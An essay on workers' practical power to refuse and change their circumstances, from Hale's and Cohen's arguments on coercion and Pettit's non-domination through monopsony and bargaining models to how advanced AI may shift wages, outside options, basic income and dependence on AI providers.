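The platform can make its demand because it owns the app, and the courier needs someone else's property to earn a living. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), the American legal scholar Robert Hale argued that every market involves this kind of pressure. He rejected the view that people are free of coercion as long as the government does little more than protect property and enforce contracts. When the law protects an owner's property, it forces everyone else to keep away from it, even if they would use it peacefully, and the owner can lift the ban for anyone who meets his terms. In one of Hale's examples, a buyer pays five cents for legal permission to eat a particular bag of peanuts.

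A worker with no property has to eat, but the food around him belongs to other people. He could grow his own if he had land, or make things to sell if he had equipment, but other people own those too. Unless he works for one of the owners, he starves. Hale concluded that the law of property coerces him into wage work. How much any one employer can demand depends on how hard it is to find another.

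Customers and workers can apply pressure too, by withholding their money or their labour. An employer who pays more than his workers need to stay fit for work usually does so because he fears losing them. Hale called this coercion as well, and insisted that the word carried no blame. He thought each person's income depended on how strongly she could pressure others and resist their pressure. Even what economists call a worker's productivity was, in his view, a measure of how much her leaving would hurt the employer.

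*Are markets coercive?* (2026) objects that this reasoning would make every right coercive. A person's right to her own body is also a legal right to keep others out, so someone who refuses to donate a kidney would be coercing the patient who needs it. Calling the courier's terms coercive then doesn't distinguish them from any others. Hale could accept this, since he wanted a neutral word, but a neutral word can't support a complaint about low pay. The paper keeps his factual point that property restricts what other people can do, but weighs each restriction by how important the lost options are, how many alternatives remain and how directly one party controls the other. By all three measures, property severely restricts a worker who has no other income and lives in a town with one employer. It also restricts a worker who has many possible employers and unemployment insurance, but less severely.

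### The locked room

Counting alternatives is harder when any one worker could leave but they could not all leave. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Any of them could use it to open the door, but only one person could get out before the door locked for good. Nobody tries to leave. Each of the ten is free to go because nobody would stop her, but only as long as the other nine stay. Cohen called this *collective unfreedom*, and he thought it described workers under capitalism. Some workers escape, for example by opening a shop, and a few more could do the same, but there are far too few openings for everyone.

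Each of the ten people in the room can leave if the others stay, but none of them can leave together with a friend. That limits what each person can do, whether or not groups have a freedom of their own. It therefore answers the main objection, which is that nobody seems to have lost anything if each person is free to go, and that there is no separate group that could be unfree. Critics also object that the idea covers trivial cases, such as forty passengers who can't all sit in the front seat of a bus. The passengers do face a limit of the same kind, but how much it matters depends on what is scarce, and nobody's life goes badly for lack of a front seat.

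George Brenkert objected that not even individual workers are free to leave wage labor. In *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?*, Cohen (1985) defended his original argument that they are free, because there are more ways out than people trying to take them. But the chance to open a shop is of little use to a worker who can't afford the stock and deposit, so an assessor should count only the ways out that the person has the means to take.

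The room example also shows how evidence from people who left can mislead. A courier who left for a dispatch job last spring shows that someone could leave, but if there was only one dispatch job, her taking it made leaving harder for the other couriers.

### Power that nobody has used yet

Sometimes a person faces no obstacle only because someone who could impose one is in a good mood. Pettit extends Berlin's argument about adaptation to argue that the person is still unfree. Berlin pictured a person's options as open doors, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, and Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could close them.

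Suppose the courier wants to be able to work either Saturdays or Sundays, but a manager who dislikes her offers only Saturdays. By Berlin's test, she is not free to choose between them, because one option is closed to her. She laughs at the manager's jokes and praises his decisions until he likes her enough to let her work either day. If freedom is only the absence of interference, she has made herself free by flattering him. Pettit thinks this conclusion is as absurd as saying that people can become free by giving up their wishes. IEET's *Freedom*, which summarizes his reasoning, calls it the ingratiation argument. Pettit concludes that a person is free only if nobody has the power to take away their options at will. He calls this freedom as non-domination and traces it to the republicans of ancient Rome and early modern Europe.

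Pettit's favourite illustration is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald lets her do nearly anything she likes, except eat macaroons, which she hides from him. But she has this latitude only because he allows it, and under the law of the time he could have taken it away. Pettit accepts some kinds of interference. A law restricts people without dominating them if they share control over it, just as Odysseus's crew didn't dominate him when they tied him up on his own orders.

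Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that non-interference already covers such cases. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* explains that, in their view, a person's freedom today depends partly on how likely others are to interfere with her later. They also consider which actions she can combine. Suppose couriers who criticise the platform in public have a 30% chance of losing their accounts. A courier is free to criticise it or to keep riding, but she has only a 70% chance of managing both. So she has lost some freedom, even if she keeps quiet and nothing happens to her. The manager's flatterer has lost some too, because she can't both choose her day and speak her mind.

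When interference is very unlikely, Carter and Kramer see no significant loss of freedom. Kramer imagines a giant who is strong enough to rule a nearby village but wants only to live quietly by himself. He thinks it would be strange to call the villagers unfree.

Republicans reply that probability is the wrong thing to measure. As Goldwater explains, Carter and Kramer think slaves are unfree because their masters are likely to interfere with them, whereas Pettit thinks being a slave is itself a way of being unfree, however the master behaves. If a master becomes kinder, the slave's prospects improve but the slave's status stays the same. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that this reply leads Pettit into a dilemma, and that one way out is to concede that domination doesn't limit the freedom of someone who regards it as consistent with her own interests. That concession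 would have the awkward implication that domination doesn't limit Nora's freedom if she is contented with it.

Pettit also has critics who share his dislike of unaccountable power. Thomas Simpson argues that republican freedom defeats itself. If the people can control the state, they can also use it against any one member, so each lives under the power of the rest. Lovett and Pettit reject this argument in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, but the worry applies on a small scale to a couriers' council that decides who gets which shifts. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) answers a critic who thinks the real evil is having someone else above you, and who would replace non-domination with non-subordination.

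Carter, Kramer and Pettit would usually agree about the courier, because companies that can close accounts for no reason sometimes close them. In practice, their views differ in the evidence an assessor would use. An assessor who estimates the risk from past closures may find almost no risk on a platform where everyone has learned to keep quiet. A better measure is how often the platform closes the accounts of people who refuse or complain. If nobody has ever refused or complained, the best evidence available is the rule on who may close an account.

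### How few people leave when pay falls

Economists can put a number on an employer's power over pay. The *elasticity of labour supply to the firm*, e, is roughly the percentage of its workers a firm eventually loses when it cuts pay by 1%. In a perfectly competitive market e is infinite, because everyone leaves at once for a rival. Under *monopsony*, a term that Joan Robinson introduced in 1933, some workers stay, and the employer can pay them less than they add to its revenue. The wage that earns it the most profit is

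w = MRP × e / (1 + e)

where MRP, the marginal revenue product, is what one more worker adds to revenue.

To see why, suppose a platform pays 100 couriers 20 an hour and e is 4. To attract one more courier, it has to raise pay by a quarter of a percent, or 0.05, for everyone. The extra courier therefore costs it 20 + 100 × 0.05 = 25 an hour. It stops hiring when the last courier adds just 25, so her pay of 20 is 80% of what she adds. If e is 1.5, the raise is about 0.13, the extra courier costs about 33, and her pay of 20 is only 60% of what she adds.

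Estimates of e vary widely. In *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, Anna Sokolova and Todd Sorensen (2021) collected 1,320 estimates from 53 studies. They found that researchers tend not to report implausible negative values, which raises the published average and makes markets look more competitive than they are. José Azar, Steven Berry and Ioana Marinescu used applications on an American job board to estimate that workers produce about 21% more than they are paid, which implies an e a little under 5. Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein (2022) found that workers in American manufacturing earn about 65 cents of each extra dollar they generate, which implies an e of about 1.9.

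The lowest well-known estimate comes from *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020), in which Arindrajit Dube and colleagues studied Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for many different clients. Existing data and experiments that varied pay at random both gave an e of about 0.1. By the formula, that would leave workers with 9% of what they add. Clients may not push pay that low, since many don't know how little they would lose by doing so. But e is this low even though switching clients takes seconds, so an assessor shouldn't assume that people have much power to refuse just because leaving looks easy.

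A low e doesn't always mean that workers are trapped, because people also stay after a pay cut if they like their colleagues or live nearby. If half the couriers would ride for almost any rate because they love cycling, the platform can underpay them even though they could afford to leave. The figure also changes with the economy. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that young American workers without degrees became more likely to leave low-paying jobs when employers were short of staff after the pandemic, and that pay at the bottom rose quickly. An estimate from a year when jobs are scarce may therefore understate how easily workers can leave when employers are struggling to hire.

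### What a better alternative is worth

The monopsony formula describes an employer that sets one wage for everybody. When a worker and an employer bargain individually, economists often use

w = b + β(y − b)

where y is what the job produces, b is the worker's *outside option*, meaning the best she can get if she leaves, and β is her share of what the two gain by working together. Suppose the job produces 30 an hour and β is 0.4. With an outside option of 18, she earns 18 + 0.4 × 12 = 22.80. If her outside option falls to 10, she earns 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 18, though she does the same work just as well.

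Her wage has fallen by 4.80, yet quitting would now cost her 8 an hour, compared with 4.80 when her outside option was better. The worse alternative both lowers her pay in the job she has and makes her more afraid of losing it. Anything that changes what other employers would pay for her skills, including AI, can therefore change her position even if it never directly affects her own job.

The formula works only if b is the right alternative. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) used four reforms that changed unemployment benefits in Austria to test whether workers bargain with unemployment as their alternative. If they did, higher benefits should have raised their pay noticeably, but wages rose by less than one cent for each extra dollar of benefits. Most employed people probably don't threaten to become unemployed, because employers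 wouldn't believe them. Offers from other employers are more credible. So b should be the best job a person could realistically get, and benefits should be counted among the resources that let her hold out while she looks for it.

### Why a good job can be hard to refuse

In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that an employer has no more authority over a worker than a customer has over a grocer, since all the employer or customer can do is stop doing business with them. Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis answered in *Contested Exchange* (1990) that this holds only if a worker loses nothing by being fired. Employers can't watch everyone all the time, so they pay more than workers could get elsewhere and dismiss those who don't do as they are told. Bowles and Gintis called the difference in value between the job and the worker's next best alternative an *employment rent*. Because many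 employers do this, more people want jobs at the going rate than can get them, so an employer can replace a worker more easily than the worker can replace the job.

If a courier earns 500 a week, could get 350 from casual work and would need 20 weeks to find an equally good job, being fired would cost her 150 × 20 = 3,000. If the platform raises her pay to 550 and nothing else changes, the cost rises to 4,000. She is better off, but now she has a stronger reason to put up with a bad schedule or an insult. An assessor who treats good pay as proof of practical power would wrongly conclude that the raise made it easier for her to refuse. Higher pay increases her power to refuse only if she saves some of it, or if other employers raise their pay too.

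Suresh Naidu and Michael Carr return to the grocer argument in *If You Don't Like Your Job, Can You Always Quit?* (2022). They argue that the evidence on monopsony undermines the usual defence of employers' authority, that anyone who objects can leave. If few workers leave when an employer cuts their pay, few are likely to leave when it makes the work more dangerous or monitors them more closely. That inference is reasonable, but people may care more about some conditions than about a few percent of pay. An employer that would lose few workers over a pay cut could still lose half its staff over a humiliating dress code. Resignations after a change in conditions are better evidence about that change than an elasticity estimated from wages.

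### Leaving and complaining

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes how people let down by a firm or organisation can leave, which he calls *exit*, or try to change things from within, which he calls *voice*. Economists had mostly studied exit, and political scientists voice. Hirschman wanted to know how the two affect each other.

Exit and voice can help each other. A complaint carries more weight from someone who could leave than from someone who can't. But easy exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so they no longer put pressure on the railway, and the government covered its losses. Something similar happens when the parents who complain most move their children to private schools. Hirschman pointed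 out that a lazy monopoly may welcome a little competition that takes away its most troublesome customers.

His third term, loyalty, explains why some people stay and complain when they could leave. Loyalty can give an organisation time to improve, but it also makes exit a less useful sign of discontent. An assessor who sees that few couriers leave should therefore find out whether they complain, and whether anything happens when they do. Couriers who do neither may be content, or they may have concluded that neither would help. Constant resignations are also hard to interpret, because the couriers may have good alternatives, or the job may be so bad that they leave without another one to go to. The assessor can usually tell which by finding out where they went and what they earn now.

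### A checklist

An assessor can judge most cases by answering four questions:

| Question | What to find out | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| What would leaving cost her? | The best job she could get, what it pays, and what she would lose in seniority, ratings, housing or visa status | Relying on her own guess, or on the number of advertised jobs |
| How long could she hold out? | Savings, credit, benefits and family help, divided by weekly costs | Counting income as savings, or ignoring the wait for a first payment |
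| Who can change the terms at will? | Who may alter pay, hours or access without her agreement, and with how much notice | Treating years without a change as protection |
| What can she appeal to? | Who hears a complaint, how long it takes, and how often the worker wins | Counting a complaints form as an appeal |

People often misjudge their own alternatives. In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* (2024), Simon Jäger and colleagues compared what German workers thought they could earn elsewhere with what similar workers did earn. Workers whose pay would have changed by 10% if they moved expected a change of only 1%, and those in low-paying firms were too pessimistic. Workers who learned what similar workers earned became more inclined to look for another job or ask for a raise. So a courier may have more practical power than she thinks, but she can't use it until she finds out. False beliefs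 about the law can have the same effect. Evan Starr, J. J. Prescott and Norman Bishara found that American workers turn down jobs because their contracts forbid them to join a competitor, even in states whose courts won't enforce such clauses.

How long a person can hold out may decide whether she has an alternative at all. Even if the warehouse job pays the same as riding, a courier with no savings can't take it without borrowing a month's living costs to last until her first wages arrive. Many people are in a similar position. In the US Federal Reserve's household survey for 2024, only 55% of adults said they had set aside enough to cover three months of expenses. The assessor should also ask how long the other side can hold out. A platform with thousands of couriers loses little when one stops riding, but a small restaurant may not get through a weekend without its only cook.

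On the third question, the contract is better evidence than the manager's reputation. But a contract that fixes the rate gives her little protection if the company can offer her fewer jobs. The assessor should check every term that affects her weekly income, because a company that can't change one may be able to get the same result by changing another.

An appeal protects a courier only if someone other than the original decision-maker hears it and she can support herself while she waits. The European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024), which member states have until December 2026 to put into national law, requires platforms to give workers written reasons for closing an account and lets workers ask for a human review. If the review takes two weeks and the courier has no savings, she may miss her rent even if she gets her account back. An assessor should ask what she would live on during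 a review, and whether couriers who have appealed got fewer jobs afterwards.

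## How advanced AI changes the power to refuse and to change one's circumstances

Suppose the courier gets a job at a dispatch desk. Her work produces 30 an hour, she could earn at most 18 elsewhere, and she gets 40% of the difference, so the bargaining formula gives a wage of 22.80. Then her employer installs an AI system that plans routes and answers customers, and her output rises to 40. But the same system lets people with a week's training do most of her job, so other firms would now pay her only 10, and her wage falls to 22.

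Her wage rises by 0.40 for each extra unit of output and falls by 0.60 for each unit her outside option loses. The higher output therefore adds 4 to her wage, while the worse outside option lowers it by 4.80.

| What AI does | Output | Outside option | Wage | Hourly loss if she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30 | 18 | 22.80 | 4.80 |
| Raises output only | 40 | 18 | 26.80 | 8.80 |
| Worsens the outside option only | 30 | 10 | 18.00 | 8.00 |
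| Raises output and worsens the outside option | 40 | 10 | 22.00 | 12.00 |
| Improves both | 40 | 24 | 30.40 | 6.40 |

She might hardly notice a pay cut of 0.80, but leaving would now cost her 12 an hour instead of 4.80, and her employer keeps 18 of what she produces each hour instead of 7.20. An assessor who looked only at her pay would miss most of AI's effect. In the last row, other firms buy the same system and need people who know the trade to run it. Her pay then rises by a third, and leaving costs her only a little more than before.

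### Wages when machines can do all the work

The formula takes the outside option as given. Some economists have modelled wages across the whole market once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work at some finite cost in computing power, or *compute*, that compute keeps growing without limit, and that markets are competitive. Firms will then pay a person no more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work:

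w = A × C

where C is the compute needed to replace an hour of her work and A is what one unit of compute produces elsewhere. If replacing the dispatcher takes 100 units and each unit produces 0.20, her hour is worth 20, and it stays at 20 however rich the economy becomes. Output grows along with compute, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. People may keep some jobs that the economy can grow without, such as hospitality and live performance. But those jobs pay less than the cost of the compute that would replace them, since otherwise firms would automate them.

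Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. In the proof, some workers move to a zone without AI and produce things the old way. If they produced more there than they earned in the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But total output in a competitive economy is already as large as it can be, so their wages must be at least equal to what they could produce in the zone.

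This argument depends on workers having an outside option. Restrepo accepts that it fails if production also needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Hale's worker, who has no land of his own, could not set up such a zone. The proof also covers only total wages, so one person's wage can still fall. And it starts from an economy with no compute, so it doesn't guarantee that wages will stay at today's level.

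Korinek and Suh (2024) are less reassuring about wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines become able to do ever more complex tasks. In their model, automation at first raises wages because it makes the economy more productive while labor is still scarce. Past a certain point labor is no longer scarce, even though some tasks still need people, and wages fall to the return on an extra machine. Investment puts upward pressure on wages, because a larger stock of machines makes the remaining human tasks valuable again.

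The long-run effect on wages depends on how many very hard tasks there are. If there are always enough of them, wages can rise forever. If human work has a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. In the baseline AGI scenario in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), machines can do every task within 20 years, and growth reaches 18% a year but wages collapse. In another scenario, AI quickly automates office work but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse and later recover, but the recovery would come too late for a worker whose savings last two months.

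Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could raise wages considerably, though society would give up a growing share of output. Reserving some jobs for people, such as judge and priest, could also keep labour scarce. No single worker can choose either policy. Both models also assume competitive labour markets, where workers can change employers freely. They therefore describe how the whole market for a person's work could shrink, but leave out the extra power employers have when workers can't easily move.

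### Fewer openings for young workers

The best current evidence on outside options comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which followed between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month through records from the payroll company ADP. The study sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the data show no sign of widespread job losses.

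The gap came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not quit or lose their jobs more often than before, and base pay changed little. A 24-year-old claims handler may therefore have the same job and pay but less power to refuse, because fewer firms would hire her if she left.

The effect also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to the system from those where they mostly work with it. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower for each standard deviation of exposure to automation. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations with more collaborative use. This fits the difference between the last two rows of the dispatcher's table.

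Other economists think remote work explains much of the decline. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries. In separate analyses, two standard deviations more exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about five percentage points in an occupation's junior share of new hires by 2025. When the researchers included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that juniors are harder to supervise and train remotely.

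The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) quotes the Harvard economist David Deming, who says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, although they are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

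Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation in their own data. Among young workers, employment growth was 18 points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adding Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work as a control reduced the gap only to 15 points. Adding the share of workers with degrees halved it to 9, and with all the controls together it was 8, which could be due to chance. Education may be a rival explanation, or it may be part of how AI affects jobs, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

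The two teams also measure different outcomes, with one counting how many young people have jobs and the other measuring what share of new hires are junior. The same occupations tend to be exposed to both AI and remote work (rank correlation 0.77), so separating their effects is hard with any data. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming suggests that their effects combined, because remote work had already turned junior office jobs into sets of routine tasks that a machine could take over.

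An assessor can record that young workers have fewer openings without knowing why, but the cause matters for predicting what comes next. A shortage caused by remote work could ease as firms learn to train juniors remotely, whereas one caused by AI would probably grow as the systems improve.

Exposure alone is also a poor guide to who would be stuck after losing a job. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre combined exposure with workers' savings, age, transferable skills and local job markets. Most people in the most exposed quarter of jobs were better placed than the typical worker to find other work. About six million workers were highly exposed and badly placed to find other work, many of them in clerical jobs.

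### Leaving work by choice

In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) examine how life without a job affects people and whether it matters that they chose it. The four researchers, all at Google DeepMind, reviewed studies of unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, financially dependent spouses and citizens of Gulf states where the government provides most jobs. They searched academic databases, followed up citations and searched again to fill gaps. They prioritised meta-analyses, studies that follow people for years, and natural experiments such as factory closures. They chose the studies by judgement and did not pool the results, so the review gives no single figure for how much worse off people are when they don't choose to stop working.

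Losing a job usually lowers life satisfaction and harms mental health more than the lost income can explain, though day-to-day mood often changes little because people spend more time on leisure. In Denmark, workers who lost their jobs when plants closed had a 79% higher risk of death that year and an 11% higher risk two decades later.

Retirees do much better. In several large surveys, more than 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people into retirement, about 70% showed little change in wellbeing, 25% dipped and recovered, and 5% improved. But 20% to 30% of retirees say they had no real choice about retiring, for instance because of poor health or a layoff. People who chose to retire report better physical and mental health than this group, even after researchers adjust for income, earlier health and type of job. Among mothers, those who stayed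 at home but wanted to work were worse off than those who worked for the money but wanted to be at home.

Most of these studies rely on people's own accounts of whether they chose, so they are better evidence about perceived choice than about practical power. Unhappy retirees may also be more likely to remember being forced out. Choice doesn't explain everything, however. Unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with life when they reached retirement age, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. They had no new options, but they were no longer expected to have a job. Chan and colleagues treat such expectations as a separate influence, and cite British evidence that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner or neighbours are also out of work. People who lose their jobs to AI while most others keep theirs may therefore suffer more than if the change affected everyone.

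Lottery winners are the closest real example of people whose practical power suddenly increases. In American and Swedish studies, between 85% and 89% of winners kept working, but the money let them change the terms on which they worked. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time, and others cut their hours.

### Income without work

In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), the philosopher Karl Widerquist argues that people are free only if they have the "power to say no" to working for others, and that they have this power only if they can meet their basic needs without such work. Someone with access to land might manage that, but as Hale pointed out, the law keeps most people off the land and other resources they would need. Widerquist therefore thinks that those who control the resources owe everyone else an unconditional income. Critics object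 that people who could work would live off those who do. He replies that the income compensates people for being kept away from resources that nobody made.

Such an income lets a worker go longer without a job. If the courier has 600 in savings and spends 300 a week, she can last two weeks without work. With an income of 230 a week, she can last more than eight. The income does not change the difference between her wage and her outside option, because she gets it whether or not she stays in her job.

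The research organisation OpenResearch ran the largest American trial of this kind in Texas and Illinois. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues report that recipients were two percentage points less likely than the comparison group to be in the labour market and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Their income, not counting the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower. Recipients were more likely to look for a new job and spent longer looking, but the jobs they got were no better. They spent much of the time they gained on leisure.

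This result is disappointing if the point of being able to refuse is to get a better job, but a parent who turns down a Saturday shift to be with her children has also used the power to refuse. The trial also could not test all of Widerquist's argument. Recipients knew the money would stop after three years, which made it risky to give up a career. They were a tiny part of each local labour market, so employers had no reason to offer better terms. If everyone could go two months without wages, employers might have to raise pay for unpleasant work, though landlords might also raise rents.

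A larger worry is that whoever pays the income can stop it. Ontario began a three-year basic income trial in 2017, but a new government cancelled it the next year, after some participants had enrolled in courses or signed leases. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Recipients of such payments are better protected than the subjects of Pettit's generous ruler, because they can vote and sue, but their income still depends on someone else's decision.

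Chan and colleagues find the same problem in families and in whole countries. Women with their own income are more likely to leave unhappy marriages, but no more likely to leave happy ones. After a divorce past age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, largely because women have more often given up paid work to raise children. When oil prices fell in the 2010s, Gulf governments cut subsidies and often met protests with repression. People whose labour the economy no longer needs would also be unable to resist such cuts by striking.

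This is a good objection to relying on a payment that a government can easily cancel, but a weaker one to paying people at all, because wages also depend on other people's decisions, and someone with two sources of income is safer than someone with one. Restrepo suggests that society could treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share out what it earns. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, similarly propose running AI as a commons. A legal share in an asset is usually harder to take away than a yearly grant, though a public fund, as in Alaska, is only as secure as its payout rules. An assessor should find out who could stop a person's payments, how much notice they would have to give, and what that person would have left.

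### Depending on an AI provider

People also come to depend on the companies that supply AI. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. A freelance programmer who works in Cursor had no part in the sale, but with about eleven weeks' notice she can switch to another company's model or another program. She will probably lose some time but not her livelihood. If she had only a day's notice in the middle of a contract, she could lose a client.

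Users can sometimes get a company to reverse a decision by complaining. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Users had no right to the model, so they kept access only as long as OpenAI chose to offer it.

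*Open-weight* models can make people less dependent on AI developers. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy that the developer can't switch off. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

Open-weight models can protect even people who never use them. Suppose a closed model is worth $50 a month to a programmer, and an open-weight model is worth $40 and costs $5 to run. She gains $35 from the open model, so she would switch if the closed one cost more than $15. If the open model fell further behind and was worth only $25 to her, the company could charge up to $30 before she left. Any provider can therefore demand less of its customers, in price or in other terms, when open models are closer behind.

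The four-month gap is an average, and it may be wider for the task a particular person needs. The largest open models also need far more computing power than a home computer has, so most people would have to rent it from a hosting company. That is still safer than depending on a single developer, because several companies can host the same model and compete for customers. But a developer can stop publishing new versions, and people who rely on its models would then slowly fall behind. Switching assistants also takes work if the old one stores years of notes and preferences in a form that no other assistant can read. The programmer can test her outside option by doing a normal day's work on an open-weight model before she has to rely on one.

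### Help that used to cost money

For many people, AI's most immediate effect on practical power is to make expert help cheap. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. If a courier's landlord kept her deposit, a chatbot would usually be the only help available to her.

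Some evidence suggests that such help works. In *Large Language Models Can Enhance Persuasion Through Linguistic Feature Alignment* (2024), Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim examined more than 820,000 complaints to an American regulator about financial companies. People who had probably used a language model to write their complaint were more likely to get some relief. Follow-up experiments suggested that the writing itself made a difference, though people who use chatbots may also have stronger cases or be more persistent.

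A writing aid can also improve a person's outside option. In an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market, Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton found that those who got automated help with their résumés were 8% more likely to be hired, and their employers were no less satisfied with them. But the advantage may not last once everyone has it, because, as with Cohen's locked room, what one person can gain is a poor guide to what all of them can gain together. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert used data from another freelancing site to estimate what happens when employers can no longer learn anything about applicants from their cover letters. In their model, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

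An AI model can be good at identifying medical conditions and still not help people identify them. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong with patients in written scenarios. On their own, the AI models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Many users left out important details or overlooked the right suggestion. Newer models may ask better questions, but high scores on medical exams would not show that they do.

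Professionals seem to get more out of the same technology. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave some clinicians a system that checked their decisions during visits. They made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. OpenAI helped run the study and has an interest in the result. Still, the patients could afford only basic care, and they benefited without having to know what to ask.

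AI business advice has helped some people and harmed others. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor on their phones. It made no difference on average, but owners who were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while struggling owners did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked about harder problems. A tool open to everyone can therefore widen the differences in what people are able to do.

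The outcome of a negotiation also depends on the other side's tools and information. A chatbot could tell the courier what similar workers earn, which would help because people in low-paying firms tend to underestimate their alternatives. But her employer can use AI too, and may have a better system and records of what thousands of other applicants accepted. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had AI agents bargain as buyers and sellers, and the agents running on stronger models tended to get better deals. If her employer's system has improved more than hers, the courier may negotiate better than before and still get a worse deal.

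## How to measure influence over institutions and markets

If the courier negotiates a higher rate for herself, the formula that sets everyone else's pay doesn't change. To change the formula, she would need some influence over the platform, the law or the market for deliveries. Political scientists have disagreed since the 1950s about what evidence would show that someone has such influence.

### Three views of power

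Robert Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. For *Who Governs?* (1961), he studied decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. He recorded who proposed what, who objected and whose proposals went through. Few people had much influence in more than one of these areas, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. An assessor could use the same method on the platform by listing its disputes with couriers, what each side asked for and how each dispute ended.

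Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method misses disputes that someone has prevented. They imagined a professor who plans to attack his university's policy at the next faculty meeting but stays silent because he fears looking disloyal or being the only one to object. The minutes would show no conflict. Bachrach and Baratz called the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues *nondecision-making*. To find it, an observer has to learn what people complain about in private and what happened when anyone tried to raise those complaints.

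Matthew Crenson made such an attempt in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago restricted air pollution in 1949, but Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, did not do so until 1962. The company hardly needed to argue, because its reputation kept people quiet. The comparison shows that the issue could have come up in Gary, though any two towns differ in other ways too.

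In *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), Geoffrey Debnam complained that Bachrach and Baratz had confused covert control with the general bias of institutions, and that their approach led researchers to pursue the minutiae of political life. His criticism has merit, because if nobody has ever proposed sick pay for couriers, a manager may have stopped the idea or nobody may have thought of it. Withdrawn motions, unanswered petitions and organisers who lost their accounts are better evidence of covert control than the absence of a proposal.

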